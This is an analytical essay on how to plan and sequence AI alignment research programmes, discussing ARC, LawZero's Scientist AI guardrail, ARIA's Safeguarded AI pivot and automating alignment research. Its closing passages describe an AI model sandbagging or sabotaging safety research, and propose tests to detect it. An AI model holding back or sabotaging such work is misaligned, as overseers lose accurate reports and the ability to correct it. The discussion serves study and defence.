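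Work on an early product can also teach researchers things they need for the full goal. In Dai's summary, Paul Christiano has defended RLHF on roughly these grounds, arguing that aligning current models builds knowledge and skills for the harder problem of aligning much more capable ones. Dai questions how promising existing approaches to that harder problem are, and asks whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable.

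Before the product is ready, a director can arrange for a separate team or outside organisation to maintain it with its own budget. This limits the diversion, because the original researchers can advise the maintainers for a fixed period and then return to the full goal. If nobody is willing to pay for the maintenance, the product may be less useful than the director thought.

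## In what order should the work be done, and when should a programme change course?

Most programmes should begin with a cheap test of the part most likely to fail, and spend heavily on useful products only after that part passes. An early product is less likely to become the programme's main focus if the director already knows whether the riskiest part can work. The main exception is a programme that may have to stop at short notice, which needs something usable early.

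### Teach the monkey first

Astro Teller runs X, where Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops its most ambitious projects. In *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016), he imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Anybody can build a pedestal, so the team should ignore it until they know whether the monkey can learn. Many people would build it first anyway, so that they have some progress to show when their boss asks how things are going.

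The hardest part of a project sometimes lies outside the science. X's Foghorn project turned seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. The core technology was relatively straightforward, but it was hard to tell whether the fuel could compete on price. X would keep funding the project only if the team could prove this was possible within five years, and the team eventually closed it to free the money for others. Most of X's projects fail. Malik (2025), in *CEO of Alphabet's X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot*, reports that Teller puts the "hit rate" at 2 per cent.

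ARC's game between a builder and a breaker takes the rule of doing the hardest part first about as far as it can go, because one plausible counterexample can rule out an idea before anybody writes any code. ARC still follows this rule. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has recently spent little time on using explanations to define what a model should be trained towards, because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. If a method for finding them doesn't scale as well as training itself, ARC is prepared to give it up.

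The disadvantage of this order is that a programme leaves little for anyone to use if it stops early. Foghorn put no fuel on the market, and an alignment programme that has produced only a counterexample gives developers nothing to install.

### What an early test saves

Suppose a programme needs £2 million to find out whether its hard part can work and £8 million for everything else. The hard part has a 20 per cent chance of working, and the rest is certain to. A team that leaves the hard part until last spends the full £10 million before it finds out. A team that starts with it spends, on average,

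$$2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.6$$

million pounds. It has the same 20 per cent chance of success and saves £6.4 million.

Sometimes an easier part should come first, because the hardest part may also be the most expensive to test. The cheapest plan starts with the part that has the lowest value of *c*/*f*, where *c* is the part's cost and *f* is its chance of failing. Suppose the hard part costs £8 million and fails 80 per cent of the time, while an easier part costs £2 million and fails half the time. The value is 10 for the hard part and 4 for the easier one. Starting with the easier part costs £6 million on average, compared with £8.4 million for starting with the hard one.

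Early tests are also sometimes wrong. If the £2 million test in the original programme wrongly rejects 20 per cent of sound ideas and wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsound ones, the team reaches the expensive stage 24 per cent of the time and spends £3.9 million on average. Its chance of success falls from 20 to 16 per cent.

Whether testing first is worthwhile depends on how many other ideas the funder could support. A funder with £100 million and plenty of equally good ideas could expect about four successes by testing each one first, and two by funding each to the end without a test. If there is only one idea, testing saves about £6.1 million but lowers the chance of success by 4 percentage points. That is a bad trade if success is worth more than about £150 million, as a solution to alignment surely would be.

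X can tolerate dropping a good project by mistake because it has others waiting. Alignment has fewer alternatives, and ARC's standard probably rules out many ideas that would work in practice. For example, ARC rejected a prize-winning idea that closely resembles Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which have since helped to find real faults. When someone finds a counterexample to an idea, it makes sense to look for that particular failure, but not for the whole field to abandon the idea.

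### When the useful part should come first

We have so far assumed that the £8 million part is worthless by itself. Suppose instead that it would be worth £3 million to its users even if the hard part failed. Stopping early then avoids spending £8 million but loses £3 million of value, so the average saving falls from £6.4 million to £4 million. If the part would be worth more than £8 million by itself, the team should build it whether or not the hard part succeeds.

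In that case the order matters mainly if the programme might end early. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the money runs out after the first stage, a team that starts with the hard part has the same chance of leaving nothing usable. Starting with the useful part would at least leave it with a product. The earlier comparison of designs A and B was about how much of the full goal to give up for such a product, whereas here both teams plan to build everything.

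Starting with the useful part can hide a lack of progress on the core. After spending £8 million, the team can truthfully report that it has done 80 per cent of the work, even though its chance of reaching the full goal is still 20 per cent, as it was on the first day. A director can guard against this by reporting the estimated chance of full success separately from the list of finished products. If the core needs only a couple of people, they can work on it while the others build the useful part.

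### Mistakes worth making

Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) defends working on ideas that don't look good enough. Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but expected progress to come from correcting and combining inadequate ones. Copernicus's model of the planets, for example, at first predicted observations less accurately than the Earth-centred model it replaced. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied Yutaka Taniyama's ability to make many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". The two formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem.

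Shimi applied the same reasoning to ELK. Despite disagreeing with ARC's constraints, its statement of the problem and every solution so far, Shimi thought the work was valuable because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

One reader replied that many ideas that looked like rubbish really were rubbish, and asked how anyone could recognise the good ones beforehand. The same reader noted that many odd ideas in the history of science turned out to solve some important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve this particular one. Another reader said that the problem might have no solution, and that some people should try to prove that, as Kurt Gödel did when other mathematicians hoped for a system that was both complete and consistent. Shimi was open to such arguments.

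These replies show that a mistake must do something more to be productive. For a research director, the most useful thing it can do is improve the next attempt. Suppose a failed £2 million test reveals why an idea doesn't work, which raises the next idea's chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent. If success is worth £100 million, the explanation is worth about £9 million after the extra building costs, several times the price of the test. A team can use Teller's rule to decide when to stop, but if it stops without finding out why the idea failed, it loses most of what it has paid for. So when a team closes a project, it should write down which assumption failed and which other ideas depend on it.

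### Scientist AI, a plan with early uses

Some programmes try to get the benefits of both orders. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with Yoshua Bengio as its scientific director, is developing *Scientist AI*, a system that would predict what is true without having goals of its own.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) argues for the design and names three main uses: speeding up the work of human scientists, acting as a guardrail that checks what other AIs propose to do, and helping people build smarter AI more safely.

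By 2026 the plan put the guardrail first. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the plan should produce an "anytime answer", because nobody knows how much time is left. An early, rough guardrail would reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers time to build an agent with guarantees of its own. With more time, the theoretical guarantees would become stronger. Bengio expects that the mathematics won't strictly apply to the early version, because that version won't meet all the conditions.

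### How Scientist AI would work

Today's language models learn to continue human-written text, so they learn what a person would say. LawZero would use much the same text but label most of it as *communication acts*, or records that somebody made a claim. It would label a much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model would have to explain why they wrote it, and false beliefs within a group may explain this better than a flat Earth does. A user could then ask about the shape of the Earth using the label for facts.

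The core of the system is a *predictor*, which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability somebody would reach by starting from a fixed set of assumptions and updating them correctly on all the training data. To act as a guardrail, the predictor estimates the chance of harm if an action goes ahead, *p*, and the chance if the system does nothing, *p*<sub>0</sub>. It blocks the action if

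$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where α is a limit that people choose. If an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the left side is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it.

The training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about. If it forecast a bank run and the forecast itself caused one, that training run would give it no credit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a predictor trained in this way has no reason to steer the world. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its chance of causing a given serious harm is above a set limit. They prove that, under their assumptions,

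$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

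Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which would almost never occur by chance. But a tiny *R* is not reassuring by itself, because networks that can write good English are also astronomically rare among random ones, and training still produces them. The result therefore depends on *C*, and on the argument that training contains no signal that favours coordinated harm.

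The design has other gaps. LawZero has listed the requirements for labelling the data but has not supplied a finished method. The design also assumes that the model will learn what the label for facts means on subjects where almost all its data consists of people's claims. If the model instead learns that the label means "what a well-informed person would accept", it becomes the human simulator from ARC's diamond problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly dealt with ELK. Their safety argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

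### How far Scientist AI has got

The theory is the most advanced part of LawZero's programme. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety argument in July and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero's *Research* page lists an overview of the design and an experiment on whether language models notice changes to their internal activity, but no test of a working guardrail.

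LawZero has also grown. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff, and Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reported that it had not decided what its final product would be. That month it also received computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components (LawZero, 2026). A LawZero press release on PR Newswire announces a joint commitment of up to 300 million dollars from Canada and Germany.

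Even an early guardrail could improve safety on its own, because companies already use monitors and could add another. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that a less intelligent model might still help as an independent judge, since it would be trained differently from the models it watches. LawZero could measure whether its mistakes differ from theirs. However, if the guardrail doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, a company could not use the theorem as evidence that the guardrail is safe.

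The guardrail might also catch many harmful actions without ever being tested on a subject about which people are systematically wrong, which is where the central idea could fail. Researchers could test this cheaply with a small model by inventing a world in which most writers repeat a falsehood and a few measurements contradict it, then asking the model for the facts. Bengio already plans to use smaller models to show that the method improves honesty without reducing ability, so LawZero could run this test before it pays for a large model.

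The agent at the end of the plan would need about as much computing power as the leading models, and Bengio says LawZero could not afford that by itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls the full plan undoable, but its author still intends to adopt the idea of "anytime preparedness" and do some work that will be useful soon alongside work that will be useful later. Such planning makes sense whether or not Scientist AI succeeds.

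### Safeguarded AI changes its plan

Safeguarded AI, the British programme that is building tools for proofs, has already had to change course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is backing it with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 as an attempt to put the guaranteed safe AI framework into practice. It aimed to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees of safety. This was meant to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, which would check an AI's outputs against a safety specification before anyone acted on them.

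The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning abilities that the gatekeeper needed. ARIA cancelled this part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. Companies would probably soon supply many of the necessary abilities anyway, so Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money. Dalrymple had not thought of stopping the selection until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it.

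Under Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, the team later also dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical machinery and moved the main demonstrations to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. One reason it gave was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives much less protection if anybody can get an equally powerful model without one. Ammann judged in May 2026 that international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely to arrive in time.

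| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models and proofs | Support the gatekeeper | Serve many kinds of software, hardware and science, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit | Cancelled |
| Demonstrations | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, other areas as the tools improve |
| Wider aim | Consensus that powerful AI needs a gatekeeper | A society that is harder to harm |

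The tools survived because they were useful without a gatekeeper. They also become more valuable as AI improves, because better models can write more proofs with them. The same progress made the machine-learning work less valuable, since it would have duplicated what companies were about to sell. A programme that expects rapid progress elsewhere should therefore invest in things that progress will make more useful, and avoid building what others will soon supply.

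### Did Safeguarded AI degrade gracefully?

The technical side of Safeguarded AI has degraded gracefully. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration is a firewall (software that controls which messages may enter a network) with a proof that it works. It could protect connections to power grids and water systems without an international agreement. Ammann's team now accepts proposals for verified security software on a rolling basis. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. Most of the products are still to come, and the programme ends in 2027.

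However, the programme has changed its goal if it is judged by the risk it set out to reduce. A gatekeeper would have restricted what powerful AI could do, whereas a verified firewall makes one target harder to attack. The firewall has no effect on an AI that gives dangerous advice or sabotages its developer's research through channels it is allowed to use. ARIA said its conviction in the original vision was unchanged, but the new plan makes little progress if success means that people deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

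Changing the goal was still better than continuing to spend on the old one, which depended on a political agreement that ARIA could not produce. But a director who changes the goal should reassess how much the partial results are worth under the new one. A proof tool that was essential to a gatekeeper may be only one of many ways to improve cybersecurity, which other funders also support.

ARIA acted fast only because somebody happened to ask the right question just before the deadline. A programme can rely less on luck by naming in advance the facts that would make it stop or change. This is easier to do early, before anyone's job or reputation depends on carrying on. For Safeguarded AI, these facts could have included a commercial model that did what the machine-learning team was meant to do, or the free release of models dangerous enough to need a gatekeeper. Foghorn had a price target,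 and Christiano has said how soon ARC might find out that its bet has failed.

### What to leave for AI researchers

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work, which left part of its programme for others' AI to finish. Other programmes could do the same with much of their research, but they would need a way to check the results.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do such research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would greatly speed up the remaining work. An ambitious alignment programme could then count as a success if it built this AI and AI completed the rest.

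Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether a definition of honesty captures the right thing, is harder to automate. People can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which work is good. So Carlsmith would automate experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. This could still fail if the AIs sabotage their work, if there are too few good examples to train them on, or if developers don't allow enough time.

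Checking can become the bottleneck even if every AI is honest. Suppose AIs produce 100 results in a week, ten experts check them, and each result takes one expert two weeks. Checking then takes 20 weeks, however fast the AIs are. If a computer can verify the proofs in 80 of the results, and the experts have already agreed on what those proofs should establish, the experts can check the other 20 in four weeks. Deciding what to prove is therefore a good use of people's time now, while much of the proving can wait.

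Christiano doubts that a late rush to find new alignment methods would go well. *Returning to ARC* predicts that if existing methods break down, people will probably gain months or years to find new ones, not decades, and immediate threats will take up much of their attention. AI may be accelerating everything while still producing conceptual work that looks good only in the short term. Even very capable AIs may struggle to divide up a problem and solve it quickly, and people may not understand an unfamiliar solution soon enough to trust it. Christiano still expects AI to help and is hiring somebody to automate ARC's work, but he argues against leaving ambitious ideas that late because AI will be most useful on projects that people have already broken into clear tasks.

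An experiment from July 2026 supports the distinction between clear tasks and open questions. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions from two unpublished research papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The experiment covered only two cases, and newer models may do better, so programmes should repeat such tests on their own problems.

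Carlsmith warns that a power-seeking model used for research might also deliberately hold back its best work, which is known as *sandbagging*. People might not notice, because they would have no better result to compare it with.

Suppose a model finishes 50 of 100 coding tasks described as research on making AI more capable, but only 30 of 100 matching tasks described as safety research. A director who estimated the model's output from the first set would expect two-thirds more finished safety work than the model delivers, and would not know the reason for the shortfall.

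A programme that plans to hand work to AI should test this on a small scale before relying on it. It could mix in tasks that its researchers have already solved, describe matching tasks in different ways, and compare the results. If the model does worse on safety work, the programme still has time to use another model or keep that work for people.
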